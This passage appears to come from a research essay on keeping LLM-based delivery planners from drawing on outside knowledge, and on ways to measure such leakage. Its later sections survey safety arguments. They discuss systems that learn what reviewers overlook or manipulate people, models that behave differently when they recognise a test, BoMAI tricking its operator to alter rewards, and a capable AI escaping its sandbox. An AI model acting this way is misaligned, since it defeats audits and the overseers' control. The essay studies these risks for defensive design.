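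Their system checks each program on the training tasks and stops at the first situation that breaks the property. It then gives the language model that task, the situation, and the program's estimates for the situation and every possible next step, and requests a corrected program. In Blocksworld, an early program estimated 4 for two blocks that had to swap places, but 5 after picking up either one, so hill climbing could not find a step that lowered the estimate. The program did not account for each block being in the other's way. The final version did, and gave 6 at the start and 5 after the first move.

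Corrections like this rely on the rules of the domain, which are the same whether or not River Road floods. Much of what a language model contributes to a heuristic may be harmless for the same reason.

The system needed an average of 3.4 programs per run, compared with 25 for the earlier method. Checking them took about 11 minutes per domain, while the earlier paper reported 206 hours of processor time. On 900 test tasks, hill climbing with the new heuristics solved 623 on average. The earlier method, rerun with the same language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 573 with greedy search. The new method did worse in Blocksworld, where it solved about 77 of 90 tasks against 84 for the earlier one. The property generalized well to tasks much larger than those used in training. In 2,700 test runs, hill climbing got stuck only once, and all the other failed runs ran out of time.

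Directness guarantees that the planner reaches the goal but doesn't determine which route it takes. In the delivery task, a heuristic could estimate 3 for the loaded van at the depot, 2 on Quarry Road and 3 on River Road. Hill climbing would then have to take Quarry Road, because only that step lowers the estimate. Swapping the two roads' estimates would send every van along River Road instead. Both heuristics can be direct, so the check would pass either one.

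With hill climbing, the planner follows a single path, and the heuristic determines nearly all of it. The better the language model's heuristic program guides the planner, the fewer choices are left to the classical part of the system. Pereira and colleagues acknowledge that unrestricted Python is harder to interpret and verify than a heuristic built from a fixed set of features. A firm that cared about confinement might accept a weaker heuristic built from such features.

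### Keeping the task out of the prompt

A language model can deliberately write a preference about River Road into a program only if it has some reason to think the program will be used there. Program-writing designs differ in how much they reveal about where the program will be used. *LLM-Generated Heuristics for AI Planning* (2025) describes a system in which a language model writes a separate heuristic for each problem, so the model sees the task the planner will solve. The heuristics by Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp serve a whole domain, and the model sees only sample tasks. This helps less if a firm works in one town, because its sample tasks will contain the same roads. The repair loop reveals more, since each failed program adds another training task to the prompt.

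In *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning* (2026), Gestrin and Seipp removed even the domain from what the language model sees. They had the model repeatedly modify heuristics written in C++, and kept programs that offered different combinations of speed and informative estimates. The best evolved heuristic solved more tasks than the strongest existing one in domains not used during its evolution. Evolution worked better when it started from a "blind" heuristic, which gives no guidance, than from FF, a strong human-designed heuristic.

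A firm could use such a program for deliveries without showing a language model its files. If River Road never flooded, the same process might still have produced slightly different C++ code, and that code might have broken a tie differently. By the strictest definition, that would be leakage. But someone could learn from the difference whether the road floods only if the code contained something specific about the road.

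If the language model has to see the domain, the firm can scramble the names first. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp tested their method with every symbol replaced by a random string. Papernotes' *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, a summary of their paper, reports that the method solved 40 of 90 Blocksworld tasks under this renaming. With ordinary names it solved between 35 and 66, depending on which language model wrote the heuristic, so it's hard to say how much the renaming hurt performance. A standard heuristic in the same software solved 24. The researchers also tested an unpublished domain called Rod-Rings, where heuristics written by OpenAI's o3 solved 58 tasks and the standard heuristic in a C++ planner solved 59.

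When Chen and colleagues scrambled the names, rewriting facts such as (at dog kitchen) as (p2 o1 o3), their language models sometimes wrote programs that solved more tasks than before. They call for more experiments before drawing firm conclusions. Still, together with the Blocksworld result, this suggests that a language model can write a useful planning program without knowing what the words mean. Writing a program may be easier than writing a long plan in meaningless symbols, because the program keeps track of the individual objects for the model.

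Another result in the summary suggests the opposite. In one set of runs, the best of 25 heuristics solved 423 tasks, and the best still solved 368 when the researchers removed the domain file from the prompt. That file contains the rules for each action, so the model presumably guessed them from the names in the sample tasks and from what it knew of these well-known domains. When the names are meaningful, then, a language model may write a good program partly from memory, so good results don't show that it read the rules.

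### Returning the canonical plan

All these designs leave the language model some influence over which valid plan the customer gets. A system can remove that influence by returning only the *canonical plan*, the valid plan selected by a fixed rule. For example, the rule could select the plan with the lowest distance, breaking ties by fewest steps and then by alphabetical order. N is then 1, and since log₂ 1 = 0, the plan itself carries no outside knowledge.

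A language model can still help to find it:

1. The model proposes a plan. If the validator accepts the plan, it becomes the candidate.
2. A classical search explores partial plans in whatever order the model suggests.
3. The search discards a partial plan only when it can prove that no way of finishing it would beat the candidate under the rule.
4. If the search finds a plan that does beat the candidate, that plan replaces it. When nothing remains to explore, the system returns the candidate.

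Suppose the language model proposes the River Road plan, which has a distance of 10. The search can't discard the partial plan that goes to Quarry Road, because that plan might also have a distance of 10, and ties go to the name that comes first alphabetically. The search completes the Quarry Road plan and returns it. If the language model had proposed Quarry Road instead, the search would have returned the same plan slightly sooner. The language model's knowledge of the roads therefore doesn't affect which plan is returned.

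This depends on the proof in the third step. If the search uses the language model's estimates to discard partial plans, those estimates must never be too high. Suppose the language model estimates 6 for the rest of the Quarry Road route, and the true figure is 5. The total would then be 11, and the search would discard the route and return River Road, so the language model would again have determined the plan. A system like LeanPlan, in which a proof checker confirms that the heuristic never overestimates, would prevent this.

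Choosing a plan at random prevents the language model from influencing the choice only if the draw includes all the equally good plans. If a conventional program draws from several plans that the language model proposed, and they all go by Quarry Road, the chosen plan will too. Finding all the equally good plans can be as much work as finding the canonical one.

### The cost of ruling out other plans

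A greedy search can stop at the first plan it finds, but a search for the canonical plan also has to show that no other plan comes before it. Good guesses about where to look don't shorten that step.

Suppose a van has 30 errands that it can do in any order, each taking one step. A well-guided greedy search passes through 31 situations, from no errands done to all of them. But there are 2³⁰, or about a billion, combinations of finished and unfinished errands, and each lies on some shortest plan. Without useful lower bounds on the remaining steps, a search may have to visit nearly all of these combinations to prove that 30 steps is the minimum. If it can prove that every unfinished errand needs a separate step, it can do the errands in alphabetical order and stop. The amount of searching therefore depends on how good a bound someone can prove, and a language model that writes heuristics with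 proofs could reduce it substantially.

No method will find the canonical plan with little computation for every task. Pereira and colleagues note that deciding whether a PDDL task has any plan is EXPSPACE-hard, which means the memory needed can grow exponentially with the size of the task. A procedure that always finds the canonical plan when a plan exists, and reports when there is none, also answers that question, so it can't be easier in the worst case. According to Chen and colleagues, some versions of PDDL are undecidable, so no program can answer the question for every task in those versions.

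A firm could choose a rule that takes less computation. For example, it could define the canonical plan as whatever a particular classical planner returns with its standard settings, which might take a fraction of a second. But this would leave no use for the language model, because a different heuristic could lead the greedy search to a different plan and so break the rule. A firm that wants both confinement and help from a language model has to spend computation on at least some proof that the help did not change the plan.

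### Whether and when the plan arrives

Even when every plan is canonical, a missing or late answer can leak information. By the same counting argument, a system that may answer at any of 60 one-second marks, or not at all, has 61 possible outcomes, which can carry up to log₂ 61, or about 5.9 bits. A choice between eight plans carries at most three. If the system holds every answer until the minute has passed, the only outcomes are a plan or no plan, and the limit falls to one bit per request, but the firm loses up to a minute on each delivery.

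To remove the last bit, the firm would have to make success independent of the language model. It could, for example, accept only tasks that the classical search can finish within the time limit without help. The language model's suggestions would then save computing time but couldn't change anything the customer sees. The firm would have to turn down the hardest tasks, where it would most want the help.

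The limit also assumes that the customer doesn't receive an explanation written by the language model, since that would also count as output. The firm could leave out the explanation or have a conventional program generate it from the supplied model.

### When the language model writes the supplied model

Even the strictest of these designs assumes that M is produced separately. A canonical plan does not prevent a formalizer from adding outside knowledge to M while translating a person's description.

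Suppose the firm describes the delivery in a paragraph that names the two roads and doesn't give their distances. The formalizer's training text includes complaints about school traffic on Quarry Road, so it gives that road a total of 13 and River Road a total of 10. The canonical plan goes by River Road. In a world without the complaints, the formalizer gives both roads 10, and the canonical plan goes by Quarry Road because of the alphabet. Write D for the description. If the two worlds are equally likely, then

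I(π; W | M, g) = 0 but I(π; W | D) = 1 bit

Although the planner is fully confined to M, the plan still reveals whether Quarry Road has school traffic. A validator can't detect this because it checks the plan against the altered file.

Confining the formalizer to the description isn't realistic. A person who asks for a parcel to go to the clinic won't mention that the van and the parcel must be in the same place for loading, that a van can't be on two roads at once, or that a loaded parcel moves with the van. The formalizer has to supply these facts from its training, or the file will be useless. The firm wants it to use general knowledge of driving but not knowledge of particular roads, and nothing separates the two when a single language model writes the whole file.

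The firm can limit what the language model supplies by dividing the work. People can write the domain once and check it carefully, and a conventional program can take the roads and distances from a database. The language model then fills in only the goal, perhaps by choosing one of 20 parcels and one of 50 places. That choice could carry at most log₂ 1,000 bits, or about 10, and a person can check it quickly. Saraiva and Kirste also fixed the rules in advance, but left the objects and starting facts to their language models.

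If the firm has no database, it can replace the roads' names in the description with random strings and put the real names back afterwards. The formalizer might still identify the town from other details, but it would probably be less likely to change a distance. The formalizer should also leave missing distances blank and mark them for a person to fill in, because invented numbers look the same as real ones in a PDDL file.

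Omissions are harder to find. If the formalizer leaves out the link to River Road, every remaining line of the file can be true, and an auditor who checks each line against the description will then find nothing wrong. To notice the missing road, the auditor has to start from the description and check that the file includes everything in it. The risk is greater because language models often work out an answer while formalising, as Amonkar and colleagues found. A formalizer that has already chosen Quarry Road might write a file that contains no other route. The search for the canonical plan would then be very quick, because the file would allow only one sensible plan.

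## Measuring the knowledge that still gets through

A firm can argue from a planner's design that the planner is confined if it returns only canonical plans or is a network trained only on artificial tasks. Most other planners have to be tested, and the measurements described so far are poorly suited to that. The drop in score after renaming does not depend on which valid plan the planner chose. Measuring the gap between feigned and true ignorance requires questions with known answers, and activation patching can find a fact that the planner never uses. A more direct approach is to give the planner a choice that the supplied model leaves open and count how often its choice matches outside knowledge.

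### The matched-pair test

For planners that read PDDL, this *matched-pair test* is still a proposal. It combines methods that researchers have used on shopping agents and other systems, but no published experiment seems to have applied it to such a planner. The delivery firm could run it like this:

1. Collect pairs of real roads in which a known fact favours one road, for example because the other floods. Ask the language model about the facts in a separate conversation and keep the pairs it knows about, since it can't leak what it never learned.
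2. Write a supplied model with two equally short routes, and confirm with a classical planner that both are optimal.
3. Toss a coin to decide which name goes on which route, and shuffle the lines of the file.
4. Run the planner and record whether it takes the favoured road.

Suppose the firm tests 200 different pairs once each, and the planner takes the favoured road 130 times. That is 65%, compared with the 50% expected if the facts play no part. The 95% confidence interval runs from 58% to 71%, which excludes 50%, so chance is a poor explanation.

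The result can also be expressed in bits. The coin toss makes each route equally likely to carry the favoured name. If the planner follows that name 65% of the time on either route, its choice reveals

I = 1 − H(0.65) = 1 + 0.65 log₂ 0.65 + 0.35 log₂ 0.35 ≈ 0.066 bits

per decision about which route has the favoured name. The confidence interval translates to between 0.02 and 0.13 bits. This sounds tiny, but a planner would also score 65% if outside knowledge settled 30% of its choices and it tossed a coin for the rest.

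The average can understate the leak on some pairs. If the planner always took the favoured road for the best-known 30% of pairs and leaked nothing on the others, the average would be 0.3 bits, even though it leaked a full bit on each of the best-known pairs. Preferences can also cancel out, so the firm should report each kind of fact separately. For example, a planner that avoids both floods and lax inspections could score exactly 50% on a mixture of the two.

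Running each pair several times would show whether a few pairs account for the result, but repeats of the same pair aren't independent evidence. Suppose the firm had tested only 20 pairs, ten times each, and the planner had given the same answer every time it saw the same pair. The 130 choices out of 200 would then amount to 13 out of 20, with an interval from 43% to 82%, which includes 50%.

### Names that models simply like

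A planner can prefer a name for reasons unrelated to the road. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, asked five models to choose between pairs of baby names, invented cities or numbers. When only one of two baby names began with a vowel, the models chose it 60% to 76% of the time, depending on the model. They chose the larger of two numbers 70% to 79% of the time. A planner with the same preference might favour x42 over x17 after a renaming, although neither label gives any information about floods.

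If the dry roads in the test happened to have names whose spelling the planner favours, the firm would mistake that preference for leakage. It should therefore balance the pairs for length, first letter and alphabetical order, and repeat the test with invented names that have the same features. If the planner's preference is just as strong with the invented names, spelling is the more likely explanation.

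The order of the options also affects which one a model chooses. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), GPT-4.1 Nano was biased towards the first product listed by 90 percentage points, and Claude 3.5 Haiku was biased against it by 35. Shuffling the order of the roads in the file stops this bias from favouring either road on average, but a planner that always takes the first road listed will still look confined to the supplied model, whatever outside knowledge it has.

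Other words in the file can also influence the choice. *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (2024) measured this effect by adding an irrelevant detail to a prompt, such as a person's love of koalas, before asking about the person's favourite food. If the detail has no effect, then half the time the new answer should be closer in meaning to "koalas" than the original answer was. *Guilt by Association* (2026) found that the rate stayed above half for every model it tested, even when the detail was about someone else. So a parcel called "raincoat1" might lead a planner to avoid River Road, and the firm should keep such names fixed or randomise them as well.

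### Matched pairs in shopping agents

The closest experiment to the proposed test comes from online search. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on searches for products, hotels and research papers. The researchers paired items that met the same requirements, one from a website the model tended to favour and one from a website it tended to avoid. Each model saw each pair in both orders, then again with the website names swapped.

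The same item did better under the favoured website's name for every model in all three domains. The difference ranged from 2.5 to 64.7 percentage points, though a few of the smaller differences could be due to chance. Because the descriptions stayed the same, the names must have caused the change. The experiment doesn't show whether the models drew on accurate facts about the websites, on rumours or on mere familiarity.

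Song and colleagues also compared pairs in which one item met one requirement fewer than the other. When the model chose exactly one of the two, it chose the worse item 68% of the time if that item came from the favoured website and 2% of the time if it came from the avoided one (medians across models and domains). The firm could similarly make the favoured road slightly longer and see whether the planner still takes it. This would show how strong the preference is, although a check on total distance would already catch such a plan.

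Another of their experiments suggests how to find the fact responsible for a preference. Some models seemed to assume that a favoured shop was cheap when the description gave no price. Adding the same acceptable price to both products reduced the preference in all five models tested, by 3 to 28 percentage points. If a planner's preference for Quarry Road shrinks once the file states that both roads are dry, flooding was probably part of the reason.

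The firm should also check that its test can detect a leak. Song and colleagues trained three small models on choices between products from invented shops, with one shop's name on the better product 80% of the time. Before training, the models chose about evenly between equally good products from these shops. Afterwards, they chose that shop's product 70% to 75% of the time. The firm could similarly train a copy of its planner to prefer an invented road, then check that the matched-pair test detects the preference.

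### Editing the file

A tester can also leave the names in place and change a fact in the supplied model so that the familiar plan is no longer the best. The firm might describe a real town accurately except for making Quarry Road longer, then see whether the planner keeps using it. This too is a proposed test for planners, based on the edited scientific papers that Xu and colleagues used to measure evidence bypass.

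Their controls included a paraphrase that kept the paper's meaning and an insertion of irrelevant text. The equivalents for a planner would be reordering the lines and adding a road that leads nowhere. If either changes the route, the planner is sensitive to the edit itself and not just to the distance.

Bypass was worst where the student model already favoured the old answer, so a firm that tests only obscure towns could badly underestimate leakage in famous ones. The test also misses a planner that reads every distance correctly and uses outside knowledge only to break ties.

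### What 300 clean trials prove

A test can give a much tighter bound if a single choice is enough to reveal a leak. Suppose the planner must break ties by taking the alphabetically first road, and the firm builds every pair so that outside knowledge favours the second. Any choice of the second road is then either a leak or a mistake. If the planner departs from the rule with probability p, it passes 300 independent trials with probability

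(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If the planner departed from the supplied model in 1% of trials, the chance of seeing no departures in 300 trials would be about 5%. After 300 trials without a departure, the firm can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%.

Without a tie rule, 300 trials show much less, because nobody can tell from one choice whether knowledge or chance decided it. Even a 150 to 150 split has a confidence interval from 44% to 56%, so outside knowledge could still be deciding up to about 11% of the choices. Lowering that limit to 1% would take roughly 38,000 trials.

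Either bound covers only the kinds of fact tested, so 300 trials about flooding give no bound on leaks about inspections. The bound is also an average over the tasks from which the firm drew its trials. If one task in 500 involves a notorious road, and the planner leaks whenever that road appears, it still has a 55% chance of passing all 300 trials.

The results also depend on the planner behaving the same way in tests as in use. Blumer and colleagues found that rewording a question, without obviously changing its meaning, could strengthen or weaken a model's preferences, so the firm should test with the same prompt and the same kind of file as in its real deliveries. A capable model might also recognise a file with two identical roads as a test and behave differently. Mixing the test tasks in with ordinary work would make this less likely but wouldn't rule it out.

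For some planners, an exact check can replace sampling. *GADAR* (2026) describes a learned planner that converts each PDDL task into a graph without names. An automatic test renames everything in a task and confirms that every number in the network's input stays the same, so a deterministic network must make the same choices. A language model reads the names, so it can't pass such a check unless another program removes them first. Even then, the check wouldn't rule out the model recognizing the task from its structure.

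### Comparing planners trained on different text

The definition of confinement compares a planner with the one that the same developers would have produced in a different world, so the closest test is to train both. A developer could take a collection of text in which River Road floods, edit a copy so that the road stays dry, and train a planner on each by the same method. If the two planners are given the same file and choose Quarry Road at rates that differ by more than chance would produce, the difference is leakage. The test works even if nobody knows how the fact reached the plan, and it can catch re-identification because it leaves the file unchanged.

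Nobody seems to have done this with a planner, but related comparisons exist. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) trained pairs of models with the same architecture, amount of data and settings, differing only in whether names in the training text were anonymised. A small training experiment by Song and colleagues is even closer. Some of their models saw an invented shop's name on the better product 80% of the time, and others saw it there 20% of the time. When later choosing between equally good products, the first group chose the shop 70% to 75% of the time and the second 25% to 28%. If the two training sets were equally likely, each choice would reveal between 0.13 and 0.19 bits about which one the model had seen. But direct training instils a preference much more easily than scattered news reports do, so these figures are weak evidence of how much an ordinary planner leaks.

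Financial researchers compare models trained on text up to different dates to test whether forecasts draw on news from after the forecast date. In *DatedGPT* (2026), scoring news headlines produced returns of 28.3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) with versions trained only on earlier text, and 33.0 with the latest version, which was trained on text from the whole period. The ChronoGPT models showed no such gain, but their forecasts were generally weak. A planner could also pass this kind of comparison because it is bad at using the knowledge it has from training.

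A less demanding version uses an old model as the control. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, asked models to judge 2,554 claims without any evidence, then asked again with the names in each claim masked. Masking cut the share of true claims that Qwen3-14B accepted from 42% to 13%, but its overall accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 67.8% because it also rejected more of the false claims. The control, GPT-2-XL, whose training text predates nearly all the events, accepted 39% of the true claims before masking and 69% after.

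This suggests that Qwen was recalling what happened. But GPT-2-XL is a far weaker model and did worse than a rule that calls every claim false, so the two models differ in much more than their dates. Lu and Setiawan partly address this problem by comparing true and false claims. Masking lowered Qwen's confidence about three times as much on true claims as on false ones, while it changed GPT-2-XL's confidence almost equally on both.

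The main obstacle to a proper comparison is cost. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) notes that models trained only on text from before a cutoff date need heavy curation and a new training run for each cutoff. A comparison about River Road would also require finding and rewriting all the relevant text, including indirect hints such as insurance prices. Two training runs on identical text can produce somewhat different planners, so the developer would need several runs for each world to measure the normal variation. Five runs per world would mean training ten planners for this one comparison. Small models would make this affordable, but a frontier model might leak facts that a small one never learned.

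### Knowledge inside the planner

A tester with access to the planner's weights can also look for outside knowledge directly, for example by training a probe to predict from the planner's hidden state whether a road in the file floods. If the probe succeeds on roads it wasn't trained on, the planner probably has the knowledge, but the plan may not depend on it.

Experiments show that information a probe can read from a model can have little effect on the model's output. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) found that probes could read three properties of a bracket sequence from a model. Removing two of them, including nesting depth, had almost no effect on the model's performance, but blocking its attention to the most recent unclosed bracket ruined it. In one setting of *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the right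 answer 74% of the time when the model had just answered incorrectly.

Lu and Setiawan found something similar in a classifier they built on Qwen's hidden states. Reducing its internal representation from eight numbers to two removed almost three quarters of the measured information about later events but lowered its score by only three points on a 100-point measure of accuracy. Most of that information was evidently in parts of the representation that the classifier hardly used.

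A failed probe doesn't show that knowledge is absent either. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) treats what a simple probe can read as a lower bound on what the model contains, and separately scores the information that the model's output layer exposes. To find out whether a fact affects the plan, a tester has to intervene. Another proposal is to erase the direction in the hidden state that the probe uses, then check whether the planner stops preferring Quarry Road but can still plan. Combined with matched pairs, this test could show both that a leak exists and where it comes from.

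### Reading reliance on context

Other internal measures estimate how far a model relies on the supplied text, without looking for any particular fact. Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, published one in October. A language model turns its hidden state into scores for the next token by multiplying it by a large matrix. Some directions in the hidden state barely affect those scores, and the researchers call the weakest 5% the *dark space*. Their *Dark Matter Ratio* is the share of the hidden state's length that lies there:

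DMR(h) = ‖P h‖ / ‖h‖

Here h is the hidden state and P keeps only its dark part.

Their evidence that this space matters is an experiment in which they gave Qwen3-8B passages that contradicted well-known facts. The model preferred the passage's answer 88% of the time, but only 22% after they shuffled the dark parts of its hidden states between positions in four layers. Its recall of facts without a passage hardly changed. The effect on a Llama model was weaker, with a drop from 83% to 65%.

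Kuleshova and colleagues' detector, DarkLens, combines the ratio with a score for the use of stored knowledge to flag answers that the supplied text doesn't support. Given one supported and one unsupported answer, it ranks them correctly 58% to 77% of the time, depending on the task and model, where guessing would give 50%. DarkLens is competitive with other detectors but far too unreliable to certify an individual plan. The models tested had 4 to 13 billion weights, and the method needs access to hidden states, which most commercial developers don't provide.

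A more basic problem for confinement is that a high score for reliance on the file could be accurate even if the planner chose between the roads because of the lax inspections, since either road is faithful to the file.

Other methods have trouble when the text and the model's memory agree. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) found that every method it tested was close to chance at telling which of the two an answer came from. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes for the same purpose, but they did worse when the answer appeared word for word in an unrelated passage, which suggests that they relied partly on matching words. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, adds that methods for tracing an answer to stored knowledge are resource-intensive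 and can contradict one another. For now, internal measures are more useful for investigating a leak that a behavioural test has found than for showing that there is none.

### The tests compared

| Test | Where researchers have run it | What it detects | What a pass does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming, with plans compared | On planners, but mostly comparing scores | Choices that depend on particular names | That the planner can't recognise the task from its structure |
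| Matched pairs | On shopping, hotel and paper searches, by Song and colleagues | A consistent preference for the option that outside knowledge favours | That other kinds of fact don't leak, or that opposite preferences didn't cancel out |
| Departures from a fixed tie rule | Proposal | Individual choices that break the rule | That rare leaks, or leaks on untested tasks, don't occur |
| Edited file | On scientific papers, by Xu and colleagues | Plans that follow memory when the file has changed | That outside knowledge doesn't break ties |
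| Different training text | On financial forecasts, in *DatedGPT*, and on product choices, by Song and colleagues | Any effect of the changed facts on the plan, by whatever route | That other facts don't leak, or that a larger planner would pass |
| Probes | On many models, but not for outside facts in planners | Knowledge that is present in the hidden state | That the knowledge is absent, since a better probe might find it |
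| Context-reliance scores | On question answering and summaries, by Kuleshova and colleagues | Answers that the supplied text doesn't support | That the planner chose between supported options without outside knowledge |

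## How much leakage matters for safety

In the matched-pair test, a planner that took the favoured road 65% of the time leaked about 0.066 bits per decision. The figure would be the same whether the planner was avoiding floods, which protects the vans, or seeking out lax inspections, which helps illegal cargo get through. A measurement in bits therefore can't show how dangerous a leak is, because that depends on which facts reach the plan and what the planner uses them for.

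Researchers disagree about how much limiting an AI system's knowledge makes it safer. Some want to build systems that know little about the world, and especially about people. Others accept that capable systems will know a great deal, and try to make them safe by checking their output or by training them to have no reason to misuse what they know.

### Knowing the people who check

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) argue that safety researchers should put more effort into AI systems that don't model people. They use "human model" mostly to mean a learned model of what people want or approve of, but also to mean models of how people think and behave.

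Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is that audits are less informative when a system knows about its reviewers. Suppose an advanced AI system designs transit networks, and people test it on data from invented cities before trusting it with a real one. If the system knows nothing about the reviewers, a design that looks good to them probably is good, but if it has learned what they approve of, it may have found a design that only looks good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this with a student who studies past tests instead of the material, and whose high score is therefore weaker evidence of what the student knows.

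Leakage can have a large effect on safety. Suppose 60% of a system's designs are good, and reviewers approve 95% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. About 93% of the approved designs are then good. If the system learns what reviewers overlook, and reviewers start approving 80% of its bad designs, only 64% of the approved designs are good, even though the system's designs are no worse on average.

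A validator is harder to fool than a human reviewer because it applies the same rules to every plan. But it misses whatever the supplied model leaves out, and outside knowledge can help a planner find those gaps. Knowing that inspections on Quarry Road are lax could help in this way, because it is knowledge of how carefully other people check.

Kumar and Garrabrant also expect programming mistakes to do more harm in a system that knows about people. A bug that reverses the goal of a puzzle-solving system only makes it solve puzzles badly, but the same bug in a system with an accurate model of human values could make it pursue what people most want to avoid. They also think a system that models people well is only a small design change away from one that manipulates them.

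Audits aren't fully independent even when the planner has no model of its reviewers. When reviewers reject a flawed design, engineers usually adjust the system and try again, and after many rounds the remaining flaws are the ones reviewers miss. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this selection pressure to be weaker than the pressure inside a system that models its reviewers directly.

### What avoiding human models costs

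The most obvious drawback of confinement is that it makes the planner less useful. People leave things out when they specify a task, and a system that has knowledge of people can fill the gaps. More generally, people want very few of the things a system could do, and picking those out takes a lot of information. A system that has this information already has a good deal of knowledge about people.

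The objection is weaker for a delivery planner, because the supplied model and the goal provide much of that information. But they do so by describing a world that people built. Even abstract puzzles contain some information about their designers, as Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge, and a file with a clinic, a depot and a parcel contains rather more.

If systems with human models are more useful, a developer who avoids them will fall behind unless rivals agree to do the same. ARIA's decision to leave the AI part of its programme to frontier companies suggests that this competitive pressure is strong.

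A later version of the argument for avoiding human models depends more on what overseers can observe inside a system than on what the system can do. Overseers might learn to tell whether a system is reasoning about physics or about people, but it would be much harder to tell whether a system reasoning about people is trying to help or manipulate them. If the system must not reason about people at all, overseers only have to make the easier distinction.

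But avoiding human models can also make oversight harder. A system that doesn't learn to reason from people has to learn some other way, perhaps through a long search that resembles evolution, and people may find its reasoning hard to follow. Human feedback on each step would keep the reasoning easier to understand, but it would also teach the system what its overseers look for. It isn't clear whether a system that knows less about its overseers is safer than one whose reasoning people have helped to shape.

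### Training on science alone

Under a proposal called STEM AI, developers would train a model only on problems in science, engineering and mathematics, so that it would know roughly as little about people as a capable system can. They would also use transparency tools, which examine a model's internal processing, to check that it reasons only about these subjects. Such a system could still be very valuable, for example in working out how proteins fold.

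STEM AI combines data filtering with internal measurement, so it has the weaknesses of both. Treutlein and colleagues showed that a model can sometimes infer a fact that its developers removed from the training text, and scientific problems contain many hints about the people who wrote them. The transparency tools are meant to catch what the filter misses, but a tool that finds no thoughts about people may have failed to detect them.

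Ignorance also protects less as a system becomes more capable. A moderately superhuman AI scientist that knew nothing about people would have trouble deceiving them. If a far more capable one had goals that more resources would help it achieve, it would have a reason to learn about the outside world and might do so quickly. It could also build another system that wasn't confined to the sandbox.

STEM AI also couldn't help with any problem that involves people, including how to make AI serve them safely. It might therefore speed up dangerous technology without speeding up the work needed to control it.

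A network trained only on artificial planning tasks is similar to STEM AI but lacks most of the abilities that make STEM AI attractive. Its confinement is based on a proof, so nobody has to inspect its reasoning.

### An agent in a sealed room

Developers could try to ensure that an agent has nothing to gain in the outside world, instead of keeping it ignorant of that world. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes a theoretical agent with nothing to gain there, called BoMAI, short for "boxed myopic artificial intelligence".

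BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room, where it exchanges text with a human operator who gives it rewards. It chooses its actions only to maximise reward in the current episode. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and every remaining step earns zero. BoMAI can't affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then its rewards for the episode are fixed, so gaining power outside the room would not increase them.

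But BoMAI has to learn this, and its experience could fit two explanations. The reward might be the number the operator enters, or it might be the number stored in the computer's memory. An agent that believed the reward was the stored number might trick the operator into starting some outside process that later altered the memory.

Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making BoMAI favour explanations that need little memory during an episode. Each candidate *world-model*, a program that predicts observations and rewards, starts with a weight proportional to

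β^(space) / (S² N_S)

Here β is a number between 0 and 1, "space" is the memory available to the program during an episode, S is the number of internal states the program has, and N_S is the number of programs with that many states. If β is 0.5, giving a program ten more cells of memory divides its weight by about a thousand.

A world-model is *benign* if the rewards it predicts for an episode don't depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode caused. Cohen and colleagues assume that any sufficiently accurate world-model that isn't benign needs more space than the true one. They assume this because a program can save memory by treating the outside world as frozen until the door opens. Given this assumption, they prove that as β approaches zero, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign world-models approaches 1.

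The evidence for the assumption is thin, as they acknowledge. For each of ten simulated environments, they found the smallest neural network among the above-average agents. The networks were generally wider in larger environments, ranging from 8 units for a pendulum described by 3 numbers to 1,600 for a walking robot described by 24. But the network for an easier version of the same robot, also described by 24 numbers, had only 400 units, so difficulty matters as well as size. Testing the assumption properly would require comparing an environment with a larger one that contains it, and they had not found any data on that.

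The theorem also describes only BoMAI's eventual behavior. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would be safe earlier. They call the algorithm "wildly intractable". Even a benign BoMAI has an incentive to give answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct, so the problem of auditing its answers independently remains.

The argument applies poorly to a language-model planner. The memory penalty discourages a planner from modeling a changing outside world, but a pretrained model has already learned a great deal about that world before its first episode. The room and the short episodes might still limit what the planner could gain from this knowledge. However, the firm carries out the delivery plan after the door opens. If the operator rewards fast routes and never asks about inspections, the Quarry Road plan can earn full reward and still do harm outside.

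### Checks that allow for a knowledgeable planner

Dalrymple's approach to guaranteed safe AI requires proof that a system's output meets a specification, and it assumes that the planner may be both knowledgeable and untrustworthy. Part of the protection comes from the formal model, which deliberately allows for a wide range of human behaviour instead of predicting what people will do. A plan has to be acceptable across the whole range.

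Suppose a rule requires that hazardous cargo have at least a 95% chance of inspection. An automatic gate on River Road stops every van. Inspections on Quarry Road depend on people, so the model gives only a range of 0% to 100%. The verifier assumes the worst case, in which nobody inspects the van, so it rejects a plan to use Quarry Road even if the planner has information that the true figure is 30%. It would also reject a plan that relied on persuading a particular person, because the model doesn't predict how that person will respond.

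This caution also excludes good plans. The verifier would reject Quarry Road even if its inspectors never missed a van. If the model allowed that drivers might never turn up for work, no delivery plan would pass. The modellers therefore have to decide what to assume about human behaviour, and a planner could exploit any assumption that is too strong.

People can also check the model and the specification instead of the plan, which may be too complicated for them to follow. A formally verified program then checks the proof that the plan meets the specification. This addresses much of the concern about audits, because looking good to a person doesn't help a plan pass. But someone still has to specify everything the plan must avoid, which is easy for a rule that keeps a van off closed roads and far harder for a rule against manipulating people.

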